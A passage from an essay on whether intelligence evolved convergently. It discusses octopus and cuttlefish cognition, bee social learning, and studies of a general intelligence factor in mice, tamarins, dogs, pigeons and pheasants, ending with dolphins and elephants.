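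About 1.8 million nerve fibres carry information, much of it visual, into the lobe and pass it to more than 22 million small neurons. Each small neuron receives input from a single fibre, and each fibre reaches about 12 small neurons. These connections strengthen with use, so they are a likely place for storing memories. A much smaller population of neurons collects signals from dozens or hundreds of sources and probably inhibits the output, which would keep the response specific to what the animal has just seen. Both populations converge on a layer of large output cells. Signals travel almost entirely in one direction, and Bidel and colleagues found fewer loops back than chance would produce.

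The octopus vertical lobe has a similar layout to the insect mushroom body and the mammalian cerebellum, in which a modest number of inputs fan out to a great many cells and then converge again (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025, *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*). Fanning out helps a network keep similar experiences apart, and converging lets it attach a response to them. The octopus lobe is unusual because each small neuron in its middle layer receives just one input, whereas the equivalent cells in other animals typically combine several.

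This looks like convergence on a general design with different wiring, but octopuses and bees may not have arrived at it independently. *Cephalopod Brains* describes a close resemblance between models of learning in the octopus and in the honeybee mushroom body. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports that cells in the vertical lobe resemble mushroom-body cells in flies, which may point to a common origin. If the two structures share an origin, octopuses and bees are partly a single case. Their design would still have evolved independently of vertebrates, unless the shared cells are older than the split between their lineage and that of vertebrates.

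### New genetic controls

Octopuses have few unusual protein-coding genes that could explain their brains. Most of their genes resemble those of related invertebrates, and they show no sign of having duplicated their whole genome, as early vertebrates did. One exception is the protocadherins, a gene family important in building vertebrate nervous systems. *The Cephalopod Large Brain Enigma* describes a large expansion of this family, separate from the one in vertebrates. Coleoids (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) also have extensively rearranged chromosomes. According to *Emergence of novel cephalopod gene regulation and expression through large-scale genome reorganization*, this rearrangement brought genes together in hundreds of new clusters, some especially active in the nervous system.

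Another candidate is RNA editing. Cells copy a gene into RNA before making a protein from it, and coleoids alter many of these copies, especially in nervous tissue. The nautilus, a cephalopod with a shell and a simpler nervous system, edits its RNA much less, so some biologists proposed that editing drove the evolution of coleoid intelligence.

*MicroRNAs are deeply linked to the emergence of the complex octopus brain* (Zolotarov, Fromm and colleagues, 2022) tested several ways octopuses might regulate RNA, using 18 tissues from the common octopus. Most of the RNA editing fell outside the parts that code for protein. The number of microRNAs stood out. These short RNA molecules bind to the RNA copies of particular genes and reduce how much protein the cell makes from them.

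The octopus has 138 families of microRNA, compared with 107 in the chicken and 100 in the zebrafish. Ninety of the octopus's families arose after its lineage split from that of oysters, which gained only five over the same period. Of the 43 families that appeared in the ancestors of today's octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, 34 are most active in nervous tissue. Many of the new microRNAs' binding sites have stayed the same in two octopus species that separated about 50 million years ago, so these sites probably have a useful function.

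Zolotarov and colleagues know of comparable expansions only in vertebrates, and suggest that new microRNAs may be necessary for complex brains. Two expansions support this idea but can't establish it. *miRNA regulation in brain tissue space* (2026) treats the link as a correlation, which seems right, since a large brain might favour more microRNAs instead of depending on them. Disabling the new microRNAs in developing octopuses would be a more direct test. Even if they prove essential, they would be an example of parallel evolution, because vertebrates and molluscs inherited the basic microRNA machinery and then extended it separately.

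### Cuttlefish that wait for shrimp

The best-known controlled test of cephalopod self-control is an adaptation of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Alexandra Schnell, then at the University of Cambridge, and her colleagues first taught cuttlefish that a chamber marked with one symbol opened at once, one marked with a second symbol opened after a delay, and one marked with a third never opened. According to BBC Science Focus' *Cuttlefish exercise self-control, demonstrating link between willpower and intelligence*, both chambers held the same food during training so that the animals could learn the rules before they had to choose between foods.

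*Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021) describes an experiment with two chambers. One held a piece of king prawn that the cuttlefish could eat immediately, and the other held a live grass shrimp, which they preferred but had to wait for. If they approached the prawn, the experimenters took the shrimp away. The delay started at 10 seconds and rose in steps of 10 seconds. All six cuttlefish tested waited for the shrimp, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Two others refused to take part.

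A cuttlefish might ignore the prawn just because it was looking at something better, so the control condition put the shrimp behind the door that never opened. According to Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*, the animals held out for the shrimp when the door was going to open, so their waiting depended on what they had learned about the doors.

The same animals then learned that either a dark or a light marker signalled food, and the experimenters then swapped the markers. Cuttlefish that learned both rules faster also waited longer for shrimp. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* presents this as the first link between self-control and intelligence outside primates. But this correlation is much weaker evidence than the waiting itself, because the study had only six animals. With so few, an ordinary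 correlation has to be above about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the study could detect only a very strong relationship and would tend to exaggerate any it found.

Some cuttlefish waited as long as some large-brained vertebrates do in similar tests, but they may have waited for a different reason. Schnell suggests in The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self-control, like chimps and crows* that this ability comes from how cuttlefish hunt. They stay camouflaged and motionless for long periods, then feed briefly in the open, where predators can see them, so they benefit from waiting for better prey. If that is right, their patience could be specialised for hunting, and we could infer little from it about how they would handle other problems.

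### What, where and how long ago

A second set of experiments tested memory. Episodic memory is the recollection of particular past events, such as what you ate at a certain party. Cuttlefish can't tell us whether they consciously relive a meal, so researchers test for "episodic-like" memory, which means using information about what happened, where and when.

Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021) tested six young cuttlefish (10 months old) and six old ones (22 months) in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*. The animals learned that prawn meat became available again one hour after a first meal, and their preferred food, usually live shrimp, after three hours. So they had to go to the prawn's location after one hour and to the preferred food's location after three.

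During the test the experimenters moved both locations every day, so a cuttlefish had to use what it had seen at that morning's meal rather than learn a fixed place. The experimenters put the prey into the water only after the animal had made its choice, which ruled out sight and smell as cues. Both age groups succeeded, and the old cuttlefish reached the target of eight correct choices in ten consecutive trials sooner than the young ones.

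Schnell and colleagues acknowledge that six animals per group is a small sample. Their controls are good, though, and make the result hard to explain without some memory of a specific meal. How the animals judged the time is less certain. For instance, they might have told one hour from three by how hungry they were, without remembering when they had eaten.

The result is striking partly because cuttlefish have no hippocampus, the structure that supports this kind of memory in mammals. But success on such tasks does not rank species neatly. Rats and zebrafish have passed versions of the test, while experiments on great apes have given conflicting results. These findings seem to be stronger evidence that very different brains can combine information about place and time than that cuttlefish remember their lives as people do.

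### Octopus experiments and octopus stories

Octopuses are better known for cleverness than cuttlefish, but the evidence that they are clever is more mixed. In the first century AD, Pliny the Elder described an octopus wedging a stone into an open clam, and aquariums have since supplied stories of escapes. We can't tell from an escape how many attempts failed first, or whether the octopus was doing anything more than pushing its arms into every gap, which is how octopuses normally look for food. Gogola and colleagues judge that much of the older research also fell short of the standards for research on vertebrates.

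Octopuses remove jar lids to reach prey in laboratory tests, but this is weaker evidence of problem-solving than it appears. In the wild, they pull clams apart or drill through the shell and inject a toxin, and they seem to get better at this with practice. Gripping and pulling is therefore a natural response to a jar with a crab inside. To show problem-solving, an experiment has to change the task so that the usual action no longer works, or vary what the animal can see and feel.

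In one experiment, octopuses had to pull an L-shaped food container through an opening. They succeeded with the container in different orientations, whether or not they could see it. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Grow Smart and Die Young*, argue that simple trial and error can't account for how the animals did this. In another experiment, an octopus reached a single arm into a Y-shaped maze, felt a rough or smooth surface at the entrance, and learned from the texture which branch to reach into for food. This kind of choice helps to show what an arm can sense and what the animal can learn from it, and experimenters can count the errors.

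Wild octopuses also carry objects they seem to need later. Veined octopuses collect pairs of coconut shells, carry them awkwardly and conspicuously across open sand, and then assemble them into a shelter. They may be planning, but Amodio and colleagues point out a simpler possibility, that they have learned to associate the shells with surviving an attack. When that review was written, nobody had run the controlled experiment needed to distinguish the two explanations.

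The experiments are fairly good evidence that cephalopods learn flexibly, but weaker evidence that they have general intelligence, because each study tends to test a few animals on one or two tasks.

### Large brains in short lives

Most coleoids live for only six months to two years, and many die after a single round of breeding. Such short lives are unusual for large-brained animals. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and run, and the usual explanation for apes, crows and whales is that they live long enough for the benefits to make up for it. These vertebrates also care for their young and maintain lasting relationships. Octopuses live mostly alone, squid often swim in schools whose members don't recognize one another as individuals, and cannibalism is widespread in both.

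Amodio and colleagues trace the combination to the loss of the shell. About 530 million years ago, the ancestors of cephalopods began to use their shells as floats as well as armour. Around 275 million years ago, the coleoid lineage moved the shell inside the body or lost it. The animals could enter many new habitats, but they were soft and exposed. Heavy predation would have favoured camouflage and quick decisions, as well as early breeding, since few individuals survived for long. Hunting varied prey in complicated surroundings would have added to the advantage of a larger brain.

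Living species fit the explanation's claim about lifespan. Nautiluses kept their shells, and they can live for 20 years and breed repeatedly. Some deep-sea octopuses, which probably face fewer predators, brood their eggs for more than four years. But physiology may also have kept cephalopods' lives short, because they store fat inefficiently and use a lot of energy to swim by jet propulsion.

Sea slugs and their relatives pose a problem for the part about intelligence. Several of these groups also lost their shells, and they evolved fast lives and new defences such as poisons, but not large brains. Amodio and colleagues reply that cephalopods, unlike sea slugs, already had a fairly complex brain before they lost the shell. This is plausible, but it makes the outcome more dependent on history, because shell loss may have made intelligence likely only in a lineage that already had such a brain.

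*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different account, the asocial brain hypothesis. It comes from a mathematical model in which larger brains use more energy but hold more useful knowledge, and animals can learn by themselves or from others. Among the model's animals that learn mostly by themselves, brains evolve to be larger where knowledge helps them get more calories from their surroundings, and group living makes little difference.

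The team collected data on 79 species from nearly 4,000 papers and registered its predictions in advance. The analysis controlled for body size and for how closely species were related. Species that live on or near the sea floor had larger brains than those in open water, and this association was about two-thirds as strong as the one between brain size and body size. Species found in shallower water also tended to have larger brains. Sociable species showed no such tendency. The estimate for sociality was −0.26 on a standardised scale, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.60 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with no effect. The estimate stayed negative when the team looked only at squid and cuttlefish, so solitary octopuses alone did not produce the result.

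Basava and colleagues don't claim to have shown what caused brains to grow. Depth and habitat are rough stand-ins for how much food there is and how hard it is to get. Shallow water may also hold more predators, so the result fits Amodio and colleagues' account too. Comparing coleoids with each other also can't test whether losing the outer shell mattered, since all of them have lost it. In *Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods*, Ponte, Taite and colleagues (2021) sorted 52 species by the relative sizes of their brain regions and linked the groups to habitat and ancestry, which suggests that overall brain size misses much of how these brains differ.

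Cephalopods are strong evidence that a large brain and flexible learning do not require a complex social life. Social life may still have helped them evolve in other lineages, and it may be essential for the cumulative culture behind human technology.

"Asocial" is also slightly too strong for some cephalopods. Some octopuses live in clusters of dens, and mated pairs of one Pacific species share dens and food. A male mourning cuttlefish can show courtship colours to a female on one side of his body and female colours to a rival on the other. Observers have seen this only when exactly one rival is present. Cephalopods do seem to lack long-term bonds and extended care of the young. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) leaves open whether memory and related abilities in crows and cephalopods evolved under similar pressures or different ones. If the pressures differed, the case for an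 attractor is stronger, because more than one set of conditions can lead to the same outcome.

### Bees and the two-step puzzle

Bees are highly social, so they provide little evidence about whether intelligence requires social life. They are useful because their brains are so small. A bee has about one million neurons, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, and an octopus has about 500 times as many. Yet honeybees can learn to choose the pattern that matches one they have just seen, or the one that differs from it, and apply the rule to new patterns.

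In 2017 Olli Loukola, Lars Chittka and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London trained bumblebees to roll a small ball to a target for sugar water. Bees do nothing much like this when they visit flowers. Bees that watched a trained demonstrator learned the task better than bees that saw a hidden magnet move the ball, and both groups did better than bees that had no demonstration. The demonstrators had always moved the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had fixed the other two in place. When the observers found all three loose, they usually moved the nearest one, so they had evidently not just copied the demonstrator's movements.

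In a 2024 experiment, Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a harder task. To reach sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab to turn the lid of a box. The first push earned no reward, and bees without a demonstrator failed to solve the puzzle. Even the demonstrators learned it only because the experimenters temporarily added a reward after the first step. About a third of the untrained bees paired with demonstrators then learned the whole sequence without receiving that extra reward.

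Gogola and colleagues take this as evidence that bumblebees can learn from other bees what they could not invent alone, and that they have the potential for something like culture. The experiment supports the first claim well, at least for the number of bees tested and the time they had. The second claim goes beyond the result. A bee learned a sequence that another bee already knew, but the experimenters had supplied the original solution, and no chain of bees improved on it.

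### Can simple rules explain these feats?

Associative learning is the obvious alternative explanation to reasoning. In the puzzle-box experiment, a bee might first follow a demonstrator because it has learned that other bees are often near nectar. This would bring it into contact with the tabs. If the bee had come to find the sight of the demonstrator or the red tab attractive, that sight could act as a small reward for pushing the blue tab. The bee could then learn both steps without understanding why the first was necessary.

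The same objection applies to cuttlefish, which had many training trials to learn the outcome associated with each symbol. It applies less easily to the memory test, in which locations changed daily, although adding a short-lived memory for places could explain the results without anything like reasoning. Amodio and colleagues acknowledge that simple mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour and that the evidence does not yet allow a detailed assessment of cephalopod intelligence.

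In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues simulated the learning circuits of a honeybee's brain and gave the model the matching task. It learned "same" and "different" at about the rate real bees do. Its cells responded less strongly to a repeated pattern than to a new one, and the model could associate the strength of the response with a reward. This association worked for unfamiliar patterns too, even though nothing in the model represented sameness as an abstract idea.

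This does not prove that bees use the same method, and a simple explanation is not necessarily correct. Lind raised the same objection to the planning experiments with ravens and apes, so it does not apply only to invertebrates. Without further evidence, it would be inconsistent to attribute the same performance to reasoning in an ape but only to association in an octopus.

A better test is transfer. An animal with general problem-solving ability should be able to use what it learned in one task to solve a differently structured one, even when its earlier associations favour the wrong choice. The bees' switch to the nearest ball is a modest example, but the task and the reward stayed the same. There is not yet strong evidence that bees or cephalopods can transfer what they learn between very different problems.

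If association explains most of these feats, they still matter for the question of convergence, but less converged. The wormlike ancestor may already have had some capacity for associative learning, since the ability is widespread among its descendants. Cephalopods, insects and vertebrates would then have enlarged and refined a capacity they all inherited. The large memory circuits, and the range of problems each lineage used them for, would have evolved independently.

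## Whether intelligent animals have general intelligence

An animal that solves many kinds of problem may have one general ability or several separate abilities. A crow could have one mechanism for remembering where it has hidden food and another for judging what a rival has seen, and neither would help it with a new kind of problem. If clever animals are like that, evolution has repeatedly produced specialised abilities, and general intelligence may have evolved far less often than clever behaviour.

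Some psychologists think even the human mind is a collection of specialised mechanisms. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who compared it to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". They argue that a mechanism with no built-in knowledge of its task would have to evaluate every conceivable response, which would take too long to be useful. This is a good argument against a mind with no specialised parts, but a mind could have both specialised and general parts.

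A situation must also recur before selection can build a mechanism for it. Winters that kill birds without food stores do recur, whereas an innovation is by definition a response to something new. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* therefore treats innovation as a sign of general ability, while accepting that birdsong, spatial memory and imprinting (a chick's early attachment to its parent) look like separate modules.

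### Extracting a g factor

People who do well on one mental test generally do well on others. A full IQ test has 11 to 17 measures, and a single factor accounts for about half the variation in scores (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*). Charles Spearman first described this factor, called g, in the early twentieth century.

An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose researchers give 100 crows four tests and find these correlations:

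| | Memory | Reversal | Puzzle | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Reversal | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzle | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Detour | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive. Now assume that one hidden factor is the only reason the tests correlate. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For the memory test,

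loading² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64,

so its loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for reversal, 0.6 for the puzzle and 0.5 for the detour. A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, and the four squares average about 0.44. The factor therefore explains 44 per cent of the variation in scores. Real data never fit this neatly, so software looks for the loadings that come closest.

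Many animal studies use principal component analysis instead. It summarises all the variation in the scores, including noise, and so gives higher percentages. In the example, the first component would explain about 57 per cent. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component explains a share of

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

With three uncorrelated tests, the first principal component explains a third of the variance. The percentage from a small battery can therefore be similar to the human figure even when the correlations between the tests are much weaker.

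The g factor describes differences between individuals. If every crow had identical scores, there would be no correlations and no g factor, even if each bird could solve anything we gave it. A g factor can also appear in a mind made entirely of specialised parts, because something such as age or illness may affect all the parts at once. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, suggest that their own result could have arisen this way, with variation in a basic property of brain tissue producing a g factor across modules that work in quite different ways. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, go further and call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait".

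A g factor is only indirect evidence of general intelligence, because it shows that something affects performance on many tests but doesn't identify what.

### Mice, tamarins and dogs

The most consistent animal results come from mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues developed five learning tasks, and in several experiments the mice's scores correlated positively across all five. The first factor explained 38 to 43 per cent of the variation, and mice with better working memory tended to do better on the tasks. *A Modular Mind?* gives a wider range for mouse studies, 23 to 44 per cent, and treats this as similar to the human figure. But if Matzel's factors are principal components, 38 to 43 per cent from five tasks implies an average correlation between tasks of only 0.23 to 0.29. A dozen human tests would need an average correlation of about 0.45 for their first component to explain half the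 variation.

Banerjee and colleagues looked for a g factor in cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. They gave 22 captive animals 11 tasks, including reaching around a transparent barrier, telling quantities apart and getting food out of a puzzle. Because the tasks were scored in such different ways, the team ranked the monkeys on each one and fitted a statistical model to the ranks.

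All 11 tasks had positive loadings, from 0.25 to 0.54, so the factor explained between about 6 and 29 per cent of the variation in each. The monkeys' estimated general ability correctly predicted which of two animals would do better on a task 64.5 per cent of the time, excluding ties. In simulations with random scores, only about 2 per cent of runs did as well. So the factor is probably real, but it is a fairly weak guide to how a particular monkey will do on a particular task.

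In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues, 2024), 129 pet dogs of many breeds took seven cognitive tests. In one, a dog had two minutes to discover that an experimenter would reward any new behaviour. In another, it had to find the open side of a box with food inside. The researchers dropped measures that were unreliable or unrelated to the rest. The five remaining measures formed two groups, problem-solving and learning, which correlated at 0.47. A model with a common factor above the two groups fitted the data better than one without. The team checked this in a second round of tests with 72 of the dogs.

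The common factor also predicted how quickly dogs learned a task outside the battery. Among the 59 dogs that later learned which of two stimuli earned a reward, those with higher scores needed fewer trials to learn the rule and fewer to learn its reversal. This is better evidence than another set of positive correlations would be. But the factor may partly reflect curiosity or eagerness. The dogs' scores were also related to how active they were in an unfamiliar room and how much they preferred a new object to familiar ones, and one of the five measures was persistence in trying to get food out of a toy.

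### Pigeons and pheasants

Flaim and Blaisdell's pigeon study is useful because pigeons can do computerised tasks much like the ones psychologists give to people. The 22 birds, aged 1 to 18, pecked at a touchscreen for food, though not every bird completed every task. In the first task, they had to learn arbitrary pairs of pictures, each a food and an animal. In the second, they had to learn which of two coloured circles earned food, and the experimenters repeatedly switched the correct colour. The third tested whether they could remember a colour for up to eight seconds, and the fourth measured how quickly they pecked a circle when it lit up.

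The strongest correlation between tasks was negative. Birds that reacted faster tended to score worse on one measure of memory. No correlation between different tasks was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Analysing all four tasks together produced two components, which explained 36 and 32 per cent of the variation. When Flaim and Blaisdell left out reaction time, every remaining measure had a positive loading on the first component, which explained 44 or 45 per cent.

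They left it out because, in people, the time it takes to make a decision is consistently related to g, while the time it takes to move is not, and the pigeon task could not separate the two. They conclude that pigeons have something like a g factor, though they acknowledge that the sample is too small. The result seems weaker than that. Two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task, and the picture-pairing task had a loading of only 0.16 to 0.25. Older birds also had more experience of experiments, so the study can't separate the effects of age and practice.

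The choice of tasks can decide whether a g factor appears. For *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) raised pheasant chicks under identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks. A single factor explained 24 per cent of the variation, no more than expected by chance. They then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 sets produced a statistically significant factor, which explained 29 to 36 per cent. A team that happened to choose one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

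The same birds also did two versions of a colour-learning task that differed only in the colours used, green and blue or yellow and pink. Scores on the two versions correlated at −0.07, so a bird that learned quickly with one pair of colours was no more likely than any other to learn quickly with the second pair. The correlation between the two versions of the reversal task was 0.13. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, another study of pheasants, also found mostly weak correlations between similar tasks.

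In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between cognitive measures from many studies. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They describe this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. Two tests that correlate at 0.185 share only about 3 per cent of their variation.

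However, noisy tests can make a correlation look weaker than it is. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If each test had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.37 would show up as 0.185. The pheasant results suggest that reliability can be very poor, so weak correlations don't show that animals lack general intelligence, though they do show that most single tests are a bad guide to how clever an individual animal is.

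### Learning and motivation as explanations

Where a common factor does appear in animals' test scores, it may reflect associative learning rather than a general ability to reason, since most animal tests require the animal to learn what leads to food. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to work like their own in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*. They tested 38 wild southern pied babblers, group-living birds in the Kalahari, on learning which of two lids hid a mealworm, learning the new location after a switch, and going around a transparent barrier. One factor explained 59.5 per cent of the variation in scores. That figure is less impressive because there were only three tasks, and at least two of them depend directly on associative learning.

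In an early study, children's scores on a simple associative task, learning which picture went with a reward, were unrelated to their IQ. People's scores on harder tasks, such as learning that one cue word goes with three different responses, do correlate with g. In mice and birds, even simple associative tasks correlate with the common factor. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that this is because the whole situation is new to a laboratory animal, while people have had years of schooling with similar material. If so, the animal tests may be harder than they appear. Alternatively, the human and animal factors may measure different things.

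Motivation is harder to rule out. The pigeons did every task in the same box for the same food, and the experimenters kept them at 80 per cent of their normal weight so that they would work for it. A hungrier or calmer bird might do better on everything. Only 31 of the 200 pheasants chose to complete all the trials, and they may have been unusually bold or greedy. Soravia and colleagues were more careful than most and recorded each babbler's weight, how efficiently it was finding food and how quickly it approached the task. A stronger design would vary the reward and the apparatus between tasks, so that appetite for one kind of food could not produce the correlations.

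The babbler study also found that birds with lower general scores raised more fledglings per year. This complicates the idea that intelligence is an attractor, because even if a general ability varies between individuals of a species, selection won't necessarily increase it.

### Measuring one individual

The g factor can't measure how general a single animal is, and it makes little sense for a computer program that has no natural population to compare it with. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that needs only one individual's results and a difficulty score for each task. Under this definition, an individual is fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty. A fully general animal may still be quite limited if that level is low.

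Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the individual solves. Its capability is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

A second quantity gives more weight to success on harder tasks:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh.

From these they calculate the spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²), and define generality as 1/S. A small spread means that the individual succeeds at nearly all of the easier tasks and few of the harder ones.

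Two hypothetical animals attempt tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. The first solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5 and M is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. The second solves half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it can handle food puzzles but not social ones. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. The two would have the same average score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1, which gives the first animal 1 and the second 0.

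They applied the measure to data from people, animals and software. When 496 people solved mazes of varying difficulty, no single factor explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation, yet some individuals were highly general. This shows that a population can lack a strong g factor while some of its members are consistent across tasks. Ten rats that had to recognise up to 72 odours mostly scored close to zero for generality, because the number of odours they had to remember did little to predict whether they would fail. In a test of completing letter sequences, two programs that looked for regular steps in the alphabet did well overall but were less general than most people, because they solved some hard sequences and failed easy ones that followed a different pattern. On another benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than people.

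Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also offer a reason why generality might evolve repeatedly. An animal with limited brainpower will solve more problems by handling all the easy ones than by handling a few hard ones and missing easy ones elsewhere. But they assume in their proof that the problems are equally common, and in their evolutionary argument that solving each one is equally rewarded. These assumptions don't hold for an animal that depends on one difficult food source, which may do better as a specialist.

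The measure covers only the tasks that go into it, so a high score on mazes shows consistency across mazes but not on social problems. The score also depends on how difficulty is defined. When the team ranked 419 programs for classifying flowers, changing the definition of difficulty changed which program ranked as most general. This is a serious problem for comparing species, because remembering smells is a much more natural task for a rat than for a person.

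### Minds tied to bodies

Barton and Barrett, who were also among the critics in the 2017 exchange, think better tests can't fix that problem. Researchers who compare species usually try to control for differences in eyesight, hands and beaks so that they can measure the thinking between perception and action. Barton and Barrett argue that there is no separate stage of thinking to measure, because an animal's body and senses determine how it explores the world, and therefore what it learns and how it uses what it has learned.

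The first visual area of the cortex is about half as large in macaques as in humans, while later visual areas are only about 14 per cent as large. Those later areas also take part in attention, working memory and processing numbers. It is hard to separate seeing from thinking, so it may be a mistake to label some regions "cognitive" and measure their size. In apes, the cerebellum, which helps control movement, expanded faster than the neocortex, which doesn't fit the usual account that primates became cleverer by enlarging the neocortex.

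When experimenters performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of monkey, the monkeys' ability to predict the outcome depended on whether their own thumbs could move in a similar way. Human infants often fail the A-not-B task, searching the old hiding place after seeing someone move the object. A baby that fails can pass if researchers put weights on its arms at the right moment or stand it up, which suggests that the test doesn't simply measure whether the baby has a concept of a hidden object.

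In the tamarin study, A-not-B had the highest loading on the g factor of all 11 tasks, so it looks most like a measure of general intelligence in tamarins. In other species, however, posture and visual tracking can change the result. New Caledonian crows, for example, did better on the task after they had learned to follow a moving hand.

Barton and Barrett conclude that researchers should stop looking for convergence on a general intelligence that could work equally well in any body. This is a persuasive criticism of ranking animals by a single score, but a less convincing reason to think that no general ability exists. Arm weights show that a test measures more than thinking, but they don't show that thinking contributes nothing, or that an animal can't use the same learning process for food, rivals and tools. Such a process could depend on a particular body and still be general across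 the problems the animal encounters.

### The case for general intelligence in animals

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, think results from rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, though they agree that a g factor needs further tests before anyone can interpret it that way. They also accept that animals have specialised abilities, but their main argument is that these can arise in two ways. Some develop automatically with fixed content, as imprinting does. Others begin as general learning and become fast and specialised with practice, as reading does in people. An adult animal's skill at cracking nuts might therefore look like a dedicated adaptation even though the animal acquired it through years of learning.

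If animals can acquire specialised skills through general learning, specialised behaviour in an adult is poor evidence that evolution built a specialised mechanism. Researchers would have to follow animals as they grow up to see whether the skill appears without practice, and whether animals that learn one skill quickly also learn others quickly.

Comparisons between species give some support to the idea of a general ability. Across birds and primates, species that innovate more also tend to use tools and learn from others more. An earlier analysis of primates found that a single ranking of genera (groups of closely related species), which correlated with brain volume, predicted about 85 per cent of the pairwise comparisons on individual tasks. The equivalent figure for individual tamarins was 64.5 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues infer that primate genera differ from each other in general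 ability much more than tamarins do. If brain evolution mostly involved trade-offs between separate modules, we would expect species that are good at one thing to be worse at another.

General intelligence is still hard to explain, because large brains use a lot of energy and a specialised mechanism may do a particular job using less energy. *Arthropod Intelligence?* suggests that researchers should perhaps assume abilities are specialised until they have evidence of general ones. Burkart and colleagues favour a cultural explanation, in which the benefits of a larger brain outweigh the extra energy it uses when the young can learn useful skills from others. They expect this mainly in long-lived animals with high survival rates. Octopuses don't fit this explanation well, since they die young and grow up alone. Other researchers think that selection favours general intelligence directly wherever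 conditions are unpredictable, which would fit octopuses better.

The evidence seems to support a modest general component in several mammals, probably consisting partly of learning speed and partly of motivation, but the evidence for birds is more mixed. Even a strong g factor in every species tested so far would not show that general intelligence evolved repeatedly, because mice, dogs, tamarins and people are all mammals and could have inherited its basis from a common ancestor. Banerjee and colleagues prefer that explanation for tamarins and humans. A g factor in pigeons could go back further, to the common ancestor of birds and mammals. Testing octopuses or bees would be a better way to look for convergence, but it would require a battery of reliable tasks suited to their bodies and enough animals to take them.

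## Why human-level intelligence appeared only once

Several lineages may have evolved general problem-solving separately, but only one of them developed language, science and a technology that keeps growing.

Neanderthals used fire, wore ornaments, made tools from several parts and had brains as large as ours, but they were not an independent second case because their lineage split from ours only about half a million years ago. Both lineages began with large brains, free hands and a tradition of stone tools that was already some two million years old. Brains then went on growing in several populations of early humans on different continents, which makes that later growth parallel evolution. Neanderthals and the other extinct hominins (the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees) are therefore evidence about how likely the last steps were once an ape had come so far, but not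 about how likely an ape was to get that far.

### Dolphins and elephants

Dolphins and elephants are more independent comparisons, because both evolved very large brains from small-brained ancestors that were nothing like apes.

*Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* reports that bottlenose dolphins can learn several kinds of abstract rule and accurately remember sounds, sights and places. They also followed instructions from trainers on a television screen without special preparation. Some wild dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, carry sponges when they forage. *Towards a New Paradigm of Non-Captive Research on Cetacean Cognition* counts this as tool use and as evidence about how dolphins learn from one another.

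Elephants have excellent long-term memories. Wild ones break off branches to swat flies, and captive ones can use a range of unfamiliar tools. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* rates them below chimpanzees in tool use and in recognising themselves in mirrors. But the mirror comparison is shaky. To pass the standard test, an animal must touch a mark that it can see only in the mirror, and Asian elephants have reportedly done so. Dolphins can't touch their own faces, so researchers have watched for them turning the marked area towards the mirror. *Through the looking glass* (Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2022) describes a continuing debate about which movements should count.

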